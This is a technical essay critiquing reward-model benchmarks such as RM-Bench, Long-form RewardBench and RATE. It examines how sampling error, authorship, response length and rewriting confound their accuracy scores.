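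Most of the gaps between the top models are too small to distinguish from sampling error. The subsets add up to about 1,580 items (the paper gives a total of 1,816, but its averages fit the smaller number). At 75% accuracy, sampling error alone gives one model's score a 95% interval of about ±2 points. If exactly one of two models is right on a quarter of the items, the interval for the gap between them is about ±2.5 points. The top seven models are within 2.2 points of each other, so their order could easily change with a new sample of prompts. GPT-4o's 14-point deficit is far too large for sampling error to explain.

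Another problem with the first-place result is its unusually high QA score. Skywork's 3B model scored 87.5% in QA and its 8B model 85.9%, while no other model in the list exceeded 61.1%. The weighted average of the five subset scores is 75.5 for the 3B model and 72.9 for the 8B model, but their published overall scores are 74.9 and 71.5. For 19 of the other 20 models, the weighted average is within about 0.1 of the published score. The 3B model's QA score is also the only one that doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 226. These two models may have been tested on a different version of the benchmark, or the table may contain a mistake. With a QA score of 61.1%, the 3B model would have an overall score of about 72 and fall from first place to seventh.

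Huang and colleagues conclude that generative judges are better at reasoning because they can work through a solution before deciding, whereas most classifiers stay around 70%. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a general difference between the two types comes largely from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 90.2%. Of the other judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4% and GPT-4.1 was level with the 3B Skywork classifier.

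The judges' scores in the table come from selection, in which a judge sees all the responses and picks one. When judges scored each response by itself, GPT-4o fell to 41.1% overall and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 40.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 6.8% of the RAG items right, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because ties count as failures. Claude Opus 4 was an exception, with higher scores in QA, chat and writing in scoring mode than in selection mode. The paper gives its overall result as 58.9%, which is puzzling because its five subset scores have a weighted average of about 73%.

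Some judges had trouble answering in the required format. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, which its developers trained to compare two responses, gave no valid answer to 68.8% of the best-of-four items in selection mode. Its low score mostly reflects this failure, so it is weak evidence of whether the model can recognise a good long response.

### Authorship as a clue to the label

Huang and colleagues report that many of the chosen responses come from proprietary models, while the rejected ones come mostly from smaller models. The selection rule would produce this kind of imbalance even with perfect labels. Suppose 15 models answer every prompt and their answers always rank in the same order. The three weakest models can never supply a chosen response, because each has fewer than three answers ranked below its own, and the strongest model can never supply a rejected one. Real models are less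 consistent, but any stable difference in quality between them contributes to the imbalance.

An author-only baseline would measure how much this matters. A researcher could use half of the prompts to rank the generators by how often their responses were chosen, then always pick the response from the highest-ranked generator in the other half, without using the text. If this rule got 65% of the items right, a reward model's 70% would be poor evidence that it can judge long text, because a model that had only learned to recognise the style of strong generators could do about as well.

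The baseline would show how well the benchmark separates good judgement from recognition of style. A high baseline would not prove that reward models use this shortcut, because strong models write better answers on average, and a reward model that judged quality perfectly would also choose their answers more often. The difference matters in best-of-N selection, where authorship does not help identify the better answer.

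### Length as a clue to the label

The chosen responses are also longer in every subset. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

| Subset | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA | 1,463 | 1,013 | 44% |
| RAG | 995 | 640 | 55% |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | 33% |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | 33% |
| Reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 | 5% |

Huang and colleagues reply that this need not reflect a bias towards verbose answers, because detail is part of what makes a long response good. That is a fair defence of the labels, since a person who asks for a full report has good reason to reject a one-page answer. But the items may still be a poor test of whether a reward model can evaluate long responses. The shortest rejected responses in chat and writing have 200 tokens, the minimum that the researchers allowed. A reward model that prefers a 2,800-token response to one of these may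 be right, but its choice is little evidence that it can evaluate the longer response.

The reasoning subset, which was labelled by a rule, has by far the smallest gap. This could be because GPT-4o and Gemini favoured longer answers for their length, or because detail matters more in an essay than in a proof. Only a comparison with careful human labels on the same responses could distinguish these explanations.

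A length-only baseline, like the one in Preference Proxy Evaluations, would always pick the longest response. The average lengths are not enough to calculate its score, but a hypothetical example suggests what it might be. Suppose the logarithms of the lengths are normally distributed with the same spread for chosen and rejected responses, and the chosen response is longer than any one rejected response 69% of the time. Picking the longest of four would then be right about 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 46.5% for GPT-4o in QA.

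The researchers could also divide the items by whether the chosen response is the longest of the four. A reward model with 85% accuracy on items where it is the longest and 45% on the rest would probably be relying partly on length, though the remaining items may also be harder for other reasons. If proprietary models tend to write more, length and authorship are also correlated. The most demanding test would compare the reward model with a rule that predicts the chosen response from both length and authorship, fitted on some prompts and tested on others.

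### Responses that end near 32,768 tokens

The longest rejected responses in chat, writing and reasoning have 32,723, 32,692 and 32,677 tokens. All three are within 100 tokens of 32,768 (2^15), a common limit on output length. They probably stopped at such a limit, although the paper doesn't mention one. The longest chosen response in reasoning has 36,545 tokens, so a single limit of 32,768 tokens, as Huang and colleagues counted them, can't have applied to every response. They used one tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) for all the responses, so a response from a generator with a different tokenizer could have stopped at 32,768 of the generator's tokens and still have more by their count.

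If these responses did hit a limit, they are length artefacts. A chat answer 19 times as long as the average rejected one is more likely to be endless repetition than a thorough reply. A mathematics solution that breaks off has no final answer, so the rule would presumably count it as wrong. A reward model could then reject it for its missing ending, without evaluating any of the mathematics.

Such responses also distort the averages. There are about 1,000 rejected chat responses, so each 32,723-token response raises their average length by about 31 tokens. Ten would raise it by roughly 300, and the typical rejected response would then be even shorter relative to the chosen one than the table suggests. The median lengths would show whether this is the case.

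### Training on short and long pairs

Huang and colleagues used the same pipeline to make 30,000 preference pairs for training. They produced the instructions by back-translation, in which a language model reads an existing text and writes a prompt that the text could answer. The pipeline then supplied the responses and labels. When they divided the pairs into four groups by length, longer training text tended to help generative judges on the main set but made almost no difference to classifiers, as mentioned earlier.

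The researchers take this as evidence that classifiers can generalise from short responses to long ones. The result could also come from the clues in the data. The training pairs come from the same pipeline as the test items, so they probably have the same imbalance in authorship and length. A classifier could learn to prefer the style of strong generators, or simply the longer response, equally well from short pairs and long ones. Its accuracy would then be stable across the four groups even if it had learned little about long text. Testing the trained classifiers on pairs from a single generator, matched for length, would help rule this out.

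The groups used to train the generative judges differ in more than response length. If the groups have equal numbers of pairs, each has 7,500, and a judge trained on the longest group gets far more text than one trained on the shortest. The groups may also differ in their mix of tasks. In the main set, mathematics responses are about six times as long as RAG responses, and a similar pattern in the training data would put most of the mathematics in the longest group. Better accuracy after training on long text might then come from training on more mathematics. A cleaner experiment would keep the mix of tasks constant and equalise the total number of tokens.

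The base model mattered a great deal as well, with Qwen-based judges well ahead of Llama-based ones.

### Two random authors per prompt

A simpler method is to draw two models from the pool at random for each prompt. *OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this with 12 models, including several generations of Llama and the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 series. The prompts ask for an answer based on web pages, a description of a restaurant based on structured data, or a summary of a news article. OpenAI's o3 compared the two responses three times, and the majority decided the label. Its instructions put most weight on faithfulness to the source and on coverage, but also included conciseness as a criterion, which should limit any reward for mere length.

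This design doesn't require a chosen response to outscore three others, but stronger models still win more often, so a response's author remains a clue to whether it was chosen. The trained reward model may rely on that clue. Zhang and colleagues fitted this model, a classifier, to 33,000 of the pairs, and it agreed with o3 on 85.9% of 1,500 test pairs. Human annotators agreed with o3 on 81% of a separate sample of 300. On the restaurant descriptions, the classifier reached 92.0% and the humans 83%, but the human sample was only 100 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The classifier seems to have learned regularities in o3's choices that people don't share. A preference for certain models' responses could be one of them, since the same 12 models wrote the training and test responses.

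Five existing classifiers appear in the published results of both benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 ranks first in both, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 ranks second. The other three come in the opposite order, but in *OpenGenAlign* they are less than a point apart, well within sampling error. This is modest evidence that a ranking from one pool can hold in another. It does not extend to long responses, because "long-context" in *OpenGenAlign*'s title refers to the source material. The web answers are only a few sentences long, and the classifier was trained with a maximum length of 4,096 tokens.

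### Long contexts with shorter responses

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench to test whether reward models can check a response against as many as 128,000 tokens of context. Despite its similar name, Long-form RewardBench measures something else. The labels in Long-RewardBench come from automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference summary. A reward model may fail this test because it lost track of the source document, so a failure reveals little about how it would handle a long response to a short prompt.

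The benchmark shows how easily length can become a confound in pooled data. In one controlled experiment, Tang and colleagues found that the accuracy of several judges fell below 50% once the context reached 4,000 tokens. But on the benchmark's full range of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.9% at 4,000 tokens and 80.9% at 128,000. Questions about a single document make up about 45% of the benchmark's items at the longest length and only 4% at the shortest, where summaries and safety prompts dominate. Gemini's higher score at 128,000 tokens could therefore be due to the different mix of tasks.

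Its ranking tests also have an unclear chance level. The paper lists random-guessing accuracy as 50%, 16.7% and 4.2% for rankings of two, three and four responses, which is correct if a judge must get the entire order right. But the appendix defines a score that gives credit for each response in its correct position, and random guessing would then score 50%, 33.3% and 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.6% on rankings of four is about twice the chance level under the first definition and about a third of it under the second.

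Long-RewardBench's set of 1,000 pairs is its most useful part for studying authorship. In 500 pairs, the two responses come from different models. In the other 500, one model wrote both, and Tang and colleagues made one response worse by changing what the model had to read, for example by adding 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of irrelevant text or cutting 4,000 to 32,000 tokens from the context. The model therefore makes the errors itself, unlike when a researcher plants a wrong sentence, and any fixed bonus a reward model gives that model's prose still cancels because it applies to both responses.

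Each pair is labelled with the model that wrote each response, so a researcher could compare a reward model's accuracy on pairs from the same model with its accuracy on pairs from different models. Much higher accuracy on the pairs from different models would suggest that the reward model benefits from recognising the stronger one. The researcher would first have to match the two groups for task, context length and the size of the quality gap, since a small model's answer may be much worse than a large model's.

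## RM-Bench, where GPT-4o writes most of the right and wrong answers

In a pooled test set, a reward model can often pick the better response by identifying its source. Liu and colleagues released RM-Bench in October 2024 to remove that clue. GPT-4o wrote both responses in most of its pairs. The paper reports results for nearly 40 reward models in chat, code, mathematics and safety.

### Strong authors against weak ones

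*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) took many of its chat pairs from existing comparisons between models of very different strength. In 100 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response and Alpaca 7B, a much smaller and older model, wrote the rejected one. Another 95 pairs compared Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B. In the mathematics pairs, the chosen solutions were reference answers written by people, and a language model wrote the rejected ones. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the chosen solutions also tended to put the final result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it after a heading. A reward model could rank such a pair correctly just from how each solution presents its final result.

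RewardBench's code pairs avoid this problem because they compare correct code with a buggy version, but the problem could explain some very high chat scores. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a sequence classifier, got 99.4% of RewardBench's 358 chat pairs right, but scored 72.1% on RM-Bench's chat pairs when both responses had the same style. Part of that drop must come from a smaller quality gap, because a strong answer with a factual error is still much better than most of what Alpaca 7B writes.

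It is less clear how much the confound changes the ranking of reward models. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on both benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.98. Three of the 17 were very poor models included as controls, some trained on flipped preference labels. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.69, so the benchmarks agree less well on which reward models are best than on which are bad.

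### How the pairs came about

For the chat part, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 519 factual prompts and then prompted it to insert errors into its own answers. People checked that each chosen response was correct and that each rejected one contained an error. Only about a third of the prompts passed these checks. The paper's text gives 183 chat items, but its table gives 129, which *RightDiff* also uses. The chat scores in the original paper are fractions of 183 (for example, 83.61% is 153 out of 183), so they may not be strictly comparable with later ones.

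For code and mathematics, the wrong answers contain GPT-4o's own mistakes rather than inserted errors. The researchers had GPT-4o attempt each problem several times, checked the attempts with unit tests or reference answers, and kept one correct and one incorrect attempt. They dropped problems that GPT-4o always solved or never solved, which left those that the 2024 model solved only some of the time. A policy with different strengths would make its mistakes on different problems.

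The mistakes in code and mathematics are therefore natural, while those in chat were inserted deliberately. When Malik and colleagues built the factuality part of their own benchmark, they found that reward models were worse at rejecting natural errors than errors a model had been told to make. RM-Bench's chat part may therefore overstate how well reward models detect natural factual mistakes.

The safety part has 157 harmless requests that sound alarming and 284 harmful ones. For the harmless requests, GPT-4o wrote both the chosen response, which was helpful, and the rejected one, a refusal written under an over-cautious system prompt. For the harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the chosen refusals, but the rejected responses came from Llama-3.1-8B-Lexi-Uncensored-V2, a model altered not to refuse. These 284 pairs therefore have the author confound again. A reward model that always preferred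 GPT-4o's text to this Llama model's, and guessed when GPT-4o had written both responses, would get 82% of the safety items right. The top 20 reward models scored between 79% and 96%.

The reward models may not have used this shortcut, since a refusal is easy to distinguish from instructions for a bank robbery without looking at the author's style. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they are built on, which would bias a Llama-based reward model slightly towards the harmful responses. But the safety scores don't measure how well a reward model does when authorship provides no clue to the right answer.

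### Nine comparisons for each prompt

Liu and colleagues made three versions of every response. The first is GPT-4o's original, which is usually detailed and formatted with Markdown headings and lists. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a detailed plain version, and summarised that to make a concise one. The table gives the average length of the chosen responses in tokens.

| Domain | Items | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
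|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 441 | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 228 | 503 | 628 | 664 |

Each of the three chosen versions meets each of the three rejected ones, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. The results form a 3×3 matrix. These are the percentages of chat pairs that FsfairX ranked correctly:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
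|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: concise | 83.61 | 3.83 | 2.19 |
| Chosen: detailed | 99.45 | 66.12 | 49.73 |
| Chosen: Markdown | 100 | 80.33 | 66.67 |

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, where both responses have the same style: (83.61 + 66.12 + 66.67) / 3 = 72.1%. Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the chosen response is more elaborate: (99.45 + 100 + 80.33) / 3 = 93.3%. Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the rejected response is more elaborate: (3.83 + 2.19 + 49.73) / 3 = 18.6%. FsfairX almost never preferred a correct summary to a detailed answer with an error.

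The additive model gives a rough size for these preferences if we assume that the noise in the difference between two scores is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. FsfairX's accuracies of 80.3% and 49.7% in the two comparisons between Markdown and plain detailed responses then correspond to average score gaps of 0.85 and −0.01. Half of their sum, 0.42, is the effect of quality, and half of their difference, 0.43, is the effect of the Markdown version. A quality effect of 0.42 predicts 66% accuracy when the styles match, close to the observed 66.1% and 66.7%.

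For detailed against concise responses, the same calculation gives 0.39 for quality and 2.16 for detail, so detail raises the score more than five times as much as an error lowers it. The calculation also predicts 65% accuracy when both responses have the same style. This fits the detailed pairs but not the concise ones, where accuracy is 83.6%. An error seems to lower the score more in a 40-token answer than in one ten times as long.

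This looks like the dilution that might explain GPT-4o's results in the needle test, and here it appears with matched styles. But the lengths don't quite match, since rejected responses in the detailed chat versions average 406 tokens and chosen ones 351. If FsfairX's preference for detailed text were only a bonus for each extra token, this 55-token difference would account for more than half of the fall from 83.6% to 66.1%.

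### What a hard score measures

The best reward model in the original paper, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% over all domains and difficulty levels. Its hard accuracy was 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and fell to 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Scores this far below chance come from a consistent preference for the more elaborate response. The model had still learned something about correctness, since its normal accuracy was 74.7%.

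The opposite preference raises hard accuracy. A rule that always picked the plainer, shorter version would score 100% on hard comparisons, 0% on easy ones and about 50% on normal ones. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model used as a reward model, showed a mild form of this pattern, scoring higher on hard comparisons than on easy ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports results for the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The table includes two models from that series and three from the original paper.

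| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Skywork V2, 0.6B (built on Qwen3) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Skywork V2, 8B (built on Qwen3) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |

SOLAR and the larger of the new Skywork models have almost the same hard accuracy, but the Skywork model is 18 points more accurate on normal comparisons and 34 points more accurate on easy ones. *BiasReducer* reports only hard accuracy for RM-Bench, so its results can't distinguish a model like SOLAR from one like Skywork.

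The debiasing experiment in *Patterning in Practice* raised the hard accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B from 42.4% to 52.6%. Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, and normal accuracy hardly moved (70.6% to 71.2%). The reward model favored elaborate answers less, but it was barely better at finding errors. By contrast, normal accuracy also rose, by 11 points, from the first Skywork model in the table to the last.

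Top scores have since risen much further. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 91.5% for its own judge, built on Qwen3.5-27B. The original paper found that even the best reward models did worse than chance when style worked against them, so that finding is out of date for the strongest models. Some of the gain could come from training on similar data, since the prompts come from public collections that developers have had for years.

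Liu and colleagues also compared sequence classifiers with models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A DPO model can still score a response by comparing its probability under the trained model with its probability under the model before DPO training. On four training sets, the DPO models averaged 2 to 5 points more than classifiers trained on the same data. The DPO models also scored higher on normal comparisons every time, so different style preferences can't be the whole explanation. A single generator supports this result fairly well, since both types of model scored the same text and shared a base model, but the comparison would still be worth repeating on another generator's errors.

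### Four reward models and twelve data points

Liu and colleagues claim in their abstract that RM-Bench "strongly correlates with policy model performance". The evidence comes from four reward models, each trained on 60,000 preference pairs from a different data set. Each reward model was used to train a policy by reinforcement learning, starting from the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2. Liu and colleagues compared the reward models' RM-Bench scores with the policies' results in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench.

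Those p-values imply 12 data points, one for each combination of reward model and type of task. If the 12 points were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. The real uncertainty is larger because the points come from only four reward models and so are not independent. The researchers also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, on the grounds that code usually has a consistent style. With only 12 points, a choice like this can change the correlation substantially.

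A separate comparison of four reward models links higher hard accuracy in chat to policies whose chat results depend less on style. Three of the models have hard accuracies between 12.6% and 20.2%, and the fourth has 52.8%, so any trend depends heavily on the fourth.

Malik and colleagues have a larger set of RM-Bench scores, covering the 17 reward models they used in reinforcement learning. The correlation between RM-Bench score and policy result is about 0.85 across all 17, but about −0.72 without the three very poor ones, largely because the badly matched reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest RM-Bench scores. Among the nine decent, well-matched reward models, the best policy came from the one with the lowest RM-Bench score, though all nine policies were within 1.2 points of each other.

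RM-Bench scores correlate more strongly with results in best-of-N selection, where the candidates also share an author. The correlation is about 0.81 when the same three models are left out. More generally, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy had only a weak positive relation to policy performance, and that reward models of similar accuracy produced different policies. Liu and colleagues also warn that their correlation may not hold for other base models and training methods. RM-Bench is useful for rejecting bad reward models and for choosing one for best-of-N selection, but little evidence supports using it to choose among good ones for reinforcement learning.

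### Is one generator enough?

RM-Bench acknowledges in its appendix that a reward model built on GPT-4o might prefer GPT-4o's style, but notes that none of the tested models was built on it. The appendix also describes plans to add responses from Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, a reward model can learn GPT-4o's preferences without being built on it. For instance, one of the training sets used by Malik and colleagues has about 270,000 preferences from GPT-4o as a judge. But a fixed preference for GPT-4o's prose cancels out in every pair where GPT-4o wrote both responses, so it is a serious concern only for the 284 harmful requests.

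A bigger limitation is that GPT-4o made nearly all the errors. A reward model that spots one model's algebra mistakes well may be worse at spotting another's. Malik and colleagues tested something close to this in their factuality data, where some items had all four responses from one model and others had responses from a mixture of models. Neither kind was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. For tasks where a response must also obey a precise instruction, they considered it essential to take all responses from the same model, because otherwise a well-written answer that broke the instruction would be compared with a poor one that followed it.

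That is good evidence that matching authors within an item doesn't distort the ranking much. It is weaker evidence about RM-Bench, because their single-author items came from several authors, so any peculiarity of one model's errors would have averaged out. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which researchers rebuild RM-Bench with another generator and compare the rankings. Liu and colleagues describe their method as easy to repeat with any new model.

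### What changes along with length

The style matrix is an imperfect test of length bias because its three versions differ in much more than length. A 40-token summary of a 350-token answer has to leave things out. In the paper's example about Schrödinger's cat, the rejected Markdown version explains the box, the radioactive atom and the poison, but wrongly calls the phenomenon entanglement. The correct concise version is one sentence that correctly calls it superposition but explains almost nothing. The benchmark counts preferring the longer answer as an error, which is right on the facts, but a reward model that prefers it may be rewarding the correct parts of the explanation rather than the length.

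Converting the responses from Markdown to plain text seems to have changed their content, though it was supposed to change only the formatting. In the safety part, chosen responses shrank from 385 to 172 tokens on average, far more than removing asterisks and heading marks could explain. In the Schrödinger example, the plain version of the chosen response no longer mentions the box or the poison. Comparing the Markdown and plain versions therefore does not isolate formatting bias either.

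The code results hint that length isn't the main cause. The concise and Markdown versions of code answers differ in length by only about a third, compared with a factor of ten in chat, yet the first Skywork model's hard accuracy was slightly lower in code (30.7%) than in chat (33.9%). Differences in explanation, layout or wording could explain this. The model could also be worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in code. If a reward model can barely do that, even a slight preference for elaborate answers will make it get most hard comparisons wrong.

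Summarizing a response can also remove the error. Liu and colleagues describe human checks of the original chat responses but do not say whether people checked the summaries too. If some summaries lost the error, a reward model could only guess on those pairs. FsfairX scored 83.6% on concise chat pairs. Since a guess is right about half the time, at most a third of those pairs can have been guesses, even if FsfairX was right on all the rest.

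The longest average response length in RM-Bench, 720 tokens for mathematics with Markdown, is below the needle test's shortest target. A strong preference for 350 tokens over 40 doesn't imply a similar preference for 8,000 over 4,000, where the extra text is less likely to add anything a reader needs. The apparent dilution of errors is more likely to persist at those lengths, but RM-Bench has no data to test this.

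A long version of the matrix would need responses of, say, 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, with the same error in each rejected one. It would also need a better way to make them, because RM-Bench rewrites its shorter responses more. The Markdown version is GPT-4o's original, the plain version is rewritten once and the concise version twice. A reward model that scores rewritten text lower would therefore appear to give higher scores to long text, and separating the two effects requires an additional rewrite as a control.

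## Rewriting a response twice to isolate the effect of length

RM-Bench has no control for the effect of the rewriting itself, but *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced one. A language model, GPT-4o in the paper's experiments, changes one feature of a response, such as its length, and then changes it back. The final version should be about as long as the original, so if a reward model scores the two differently, GPT-4o has probably changed something besides length.

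### Three estimates of a length effect

Reber and colleagues sort responses into long and short ones. The naive estimate of the effect of length is the average score of the long responses minus the average score of the short ones. If the long responses are also better in other ways, this estimate is biased even with more data of the same kind, because a reward model unaffected by length would still score the long ones higher.

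The other two estimates use rewrites by GPT-4o, which is told to make a response longer or shorter and change nothing else. In the table, R is the reward model's score, y is the original response, L(y) is a lengthened version and S(y) is a shortened one. Every difference is the longer version's score minus the shorter version's, so a positive result means the longer version scores higher.

| Estimate | If the original is long | If the original is short |
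|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(S(y)) | R(L(y)) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite | R(L(S(y))) − R(S(y)) | R(L(y)) − R(S(L(y))) |

The overall estimate is the average of these differences over all responses. The paper also reports separate averages for long and short originals, because lengthening a short answer may change its score by a different amount than shortening a long one.

An invented example shows why the second rewrite helps. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for length and 2 points for tidy prose, and GPT-4o writes tidy prose even when not asked to. A short, untidy human answer scores 5. GPT-4o's lengthened version scores 8, and when GPT-4o shortens that version, the result scores 7. The single-rewrite estimate is 8 − 5 = 3, which combines the effects of length and tidying. The double-rewrite estimate is 8 − 7 = 1, which is the effect of length alone because both versions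 are tidy.

A long, untidy answer scores 6, its shortened version 7 and the re-lengthened version 8. The single-rewrite estimate is 6 − 7 = −1, and the double-rewrite estimate is again 8 − 7 = 1. With equal numbers of long and short originals, the single-rewrite errors happen to cancel and the average is correct. But if the long originals were already tidy, their single-rewrite estimate would be 1 and the average would be 2, twice the true effect.

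### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues also ran experiments in which the true effect should be close to zero. In one, GPT-4o changes whether a film review opens with a vowel. One of the reviews is full of scrambled words, such as "moive" for "movie". The reward model ArmoRM scores the original, which opens with a vowel, at 0.052. The rewrite, which opens with a consonant, scores 0.062, and so does the rewrite of the rewrite. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the opening vowel lowered the score by 0.010, but the more likely cause is that GPT-4o corrected some of the spelling. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is almost zero.

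The appendix gives ArmoRM's scores for four reviews that open with a vowel, including this one. All four contain scrambled words, while the seven printed reviews that open with a consonant contain none. For the four scrambled reviews, the single-rewrite estimate averages −0.018 and the double-rewrite estimate 0.0001, on a scale where the originals score between 0.05 and 0.08. The double-rewrite method works even if GPT-4o doesn't correct every typo. In the "moive" review, GPT-4o tidied the first sentence and left the rest scrambled in both rewrites, so the remaining typos also cancelled out when the two were compared.

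Another experiment used DistilBERT, a sentiment classifier, in place of a reward model. The classifier scores how positive a film review is, so length should hardly matter. The researchers built a series of data sets of about 9,000 reviews each, in which length and sentiment were more and more strongly correlated. In the first data set, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate rose along the series because it increasingly measured sentiment, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

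In a similar experiment, the researchers measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's score while selecting answers so that helpful ones were increasingly likely to be complex. The true effect is unknown, but it should not depend on this selection. The naive estimate rose again, while both rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate changed the least.

These experiments are strong evidence against the naive method, but weaker evidence that double rewriting isolates length in a real reward model. A sentiment classifier's scores should not change when a rewrite adds neutral padding or drops detail, so they can't show whether GPT-4o does either.

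### Length effects in three reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to three reward models. For FsfairX, which in RM-Bench almost never preferred a correct summary to a detailed answer with an error, the naive method gave a much larger length effect than double rewriting did. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was developed to remove several of FsfairX's biases, including length bias. By the double-rewrite estimate, it removed whatever length effect FsfairX had, but it penalized complex language. ArmoRM had little length bias and no such penalty.

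The paper plots these effects as standardized mean differences (the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation) but doesn't give their numerical values. Its appendix lists ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly sampled answers from ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Four of the original answers are short and four are long. The estimates below are based on those scores.

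| Originals | Naive | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Four long answers | | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| All eight | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.002 |

Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect itself. The 95% interval for the last figure runs from about −0.004 to 0.008. But in this sample, as in the full experiment on the same data, single and double rewriting give very different estimates.

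The two estimates differ only because the score changed between the original and the rewrite of the rewrite. For the short originals, it rose by an average of 0.025. Tidying by GPT-4o is a plausible reason, since one of these answers has "form" for "from" and another begins "Pros for ssd's". For the long originals, the score fell by 0.009. Perhaps these answers were well written and GPT-4o's versions were slightly worse, or GPT-4o may have deleted something when it shortened them and been unable to restore it. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, and double rewriting is reliable only if the first one is.

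### Lengthening does not undo shortening

Double rewriting correctly measures the effect of length under two assumptions. First, the side effects of a rewrite come from the same distribution whether GPT-4o lengthens or shortens the text, and regardless of the text it starts from. Second, rewards are additive, so the amount these side effects add to or subtract from the reward does not depend on the response's length or topic.

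The first assumption is reasonable for a feature such as an opening vowel, where adding and removing the feature are similar tasks. It is less reasonable for length, because GPT-4o has to add words to lengthen a text, which may be new facts, examples or padding, and remove words to shorten it. Suppose the padding from lengthening lowers the score by 0.5 and the tighter wording from shortening raises it by 0.2. If the true effect of length is zero, the double-rewrite estimate is −0.7, which looks like a strong bias against long text. The error has the same sign for long and short originals, so averaging over both doesn't remove it.

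Reber and colleagues print one complete example for length, an answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching. The original has about 70 words, the lengthened version about 120 and the re-shortened version about 55. The extra words in the long version add almost nothing. For example, "stress" becomes "a certain level of stress or tension", and the last sentence repeats the question. ArmoRM scores the three versions at 0.113, 0.127 and 0.138. Length seems to raise the score according to the single-rewrite estimate (+0.013) but lower it according to the double-rewrite estimate (−0.011).

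The second estimate is closer to common sense here, because the short final version contains everything that matters. But the two estimates are not for the same change in length, since GPT-4o added fewer than 50 words and then removed 60. The final version has also gone through GPT-4o twice and the middle version only once. If each pass improves the prose a little, some of the final version's advantage comes from the additional pass. The method assumes that the second rewrite doesn't improve the prose and only replaces one sample of GPT-4o's style with another.

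An example about helpfulness shows the effect of deletion most clearly. The original answer lists five hit songs from the early 2000s. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote one sentence that announced some songs but named none. Asked to make that sentence helpful again, it wrote a friendlier announcement, still without any songs. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness is 0.043, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.009. The double-rewrite estimate measures the effect of a friendlier tone, since both versions it compares lack the songs.

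Shortening an answer is rarely that destructive, but it can also remove detail from a long original. GPT-4o then has to lengthen the text without access to the lost detail. It also lacks the question, because the researchers left the prompt out of the rewriting step. They acknowledge this as a limitation, though they consider it less of a problem for length than for helpfulness. Without the question, GPT-4o can add little except restatement, so the double-rewrite estimate measures how the reward model responds to padding.

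Whether that is a fault depends on what "the effect of length" means. A researcher who worries that a reward model favors empty words wants to exclude extra content, but one studying how the score changes when a policy writes longer answers wants to include it, because longer answers usually contain more. The paper acknowledges that its instructions define the feature and that a different instruction would measure something else. "Longer, with no new information" and "longer, with relevant detail" could therefore be two separate experiments.

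The second assumption can fail too. Suppose an untidy short answer scores 3 and an untidy long one scores 5. Tidying adds 2 points to the short answer but only 1 to the long one, where each mistake lowers the score less, so the tidy versions score 5 and 6. The effect of length is then 2 points in untidy text and 1 point in tidy text. Double rewriting gives 1 because it compares two tidy versions. That estimate is useful for a reward model that will score GPT-4o's text, but it is half the actual effect for untidy text written by people.

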